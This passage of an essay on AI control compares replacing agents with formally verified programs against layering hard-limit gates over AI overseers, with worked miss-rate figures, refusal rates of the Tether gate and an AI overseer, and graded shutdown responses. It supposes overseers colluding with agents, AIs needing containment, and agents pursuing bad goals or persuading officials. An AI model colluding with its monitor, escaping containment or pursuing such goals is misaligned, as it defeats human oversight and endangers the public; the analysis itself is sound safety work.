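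So even if the conjecture is true, we might still not get a verified overseer. The conjecture offers more hope of replacing the agent, at least in jobs where people can say precisely what they want.

### Replacement, hard limits, or little difference

Tegmark's plan would make the AI overseer unnecessary by removing most of what it watches. If verified programs fly the rocket and run the power grid, there is no agent to supervise. The plan is attractive for such jobs, but for the rest, people would have to give up general agents or wait until AIs have exported enough of their skills to verified programs. Companies that didn't wait would have an advantage. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global industry standard under which hardware runs only programs that come with suitable proofs. Even then, the AIs that discover the algorithms would need containment while they worked.

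A more modest plan is for the controller to set hard limits while AIs and people judge everything within them. An action takes effect only if both the gate and the AI overseer admit it. The overseer can therefore only make the system stricter, so the theorem holds even if the overseer conspires with the agent. Suppose that 60% of the harmful actions an agent attempts would break the gate's rules, and that the overseer misses 10% of the rest. Then 4% of harmful actions get through, compared with 10% for an overseer working alone with the same miss rate. The limits also cap the damage from the overseer's mistakes, so a missed fraud can cost at most 100 dollars.

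Using Tether and the AI overseer together would also combine their needless refusals. Tether stopped 4.7% of harmless runs and the AI overseer stopped 9.7%, so the pair would stop between 9.7% and 14.4%, depending on how often both stopped the same runs.

Zheng and colleagues favour a similar division for machines. They think a small verified controller could hardly reproduce a learned system's grasp of meaning, but it doesn't have to, because the fallback and the AI can do different jobs. The 2026 Singapore document suggests having a non-agentic AI judge proposed actions. It would estimate the probability that an action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and block the action if necessary. The document also describes graded responses to suspicious behaviour, from slowing an agent's tool calls to isolating sensitive resources and shutting the agent down. An AI could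 decide when to use these responses, and a small program that the agent cannot tamper with could carry them out. Slowing and stopping an agent are easy to specify, so they suit formal verification.

Sceptics doubt that hard limits achieve much, because they don't prevent the worst harms. A cap on payments would not stop an AI from persuading an official to make a disastrous decision, or explaining to a terrorist how to grow a virus. Similarly, the Singapore guidance covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work exactly as engineered and pursue bad goals effectively. A proof might even do harm if people heard "formally verified" and stopped monitoring the AI.

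The sceptics seem right about persuasion and advice. Their case is weaker for harms that require money, computing power, machines or secret keys, because a limit on these holds whatever the AI is planning. How much such limits matter therefore depends on how many routes to catastrophe require something a program can count or check. The benchmarks for coding agents don't measure this, because they consist mostly of ordinary work and known kinds of attack.

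For general agents, the best choice seems to be a small program that enforces hard limits and a separate overseer that makes the judgements. Replacing the overseer entirely suits machines with a short specification and good sensors. A sceptic could accept the program as a gate on a general agent's actions, provided that the company also kept paying for the overseer.
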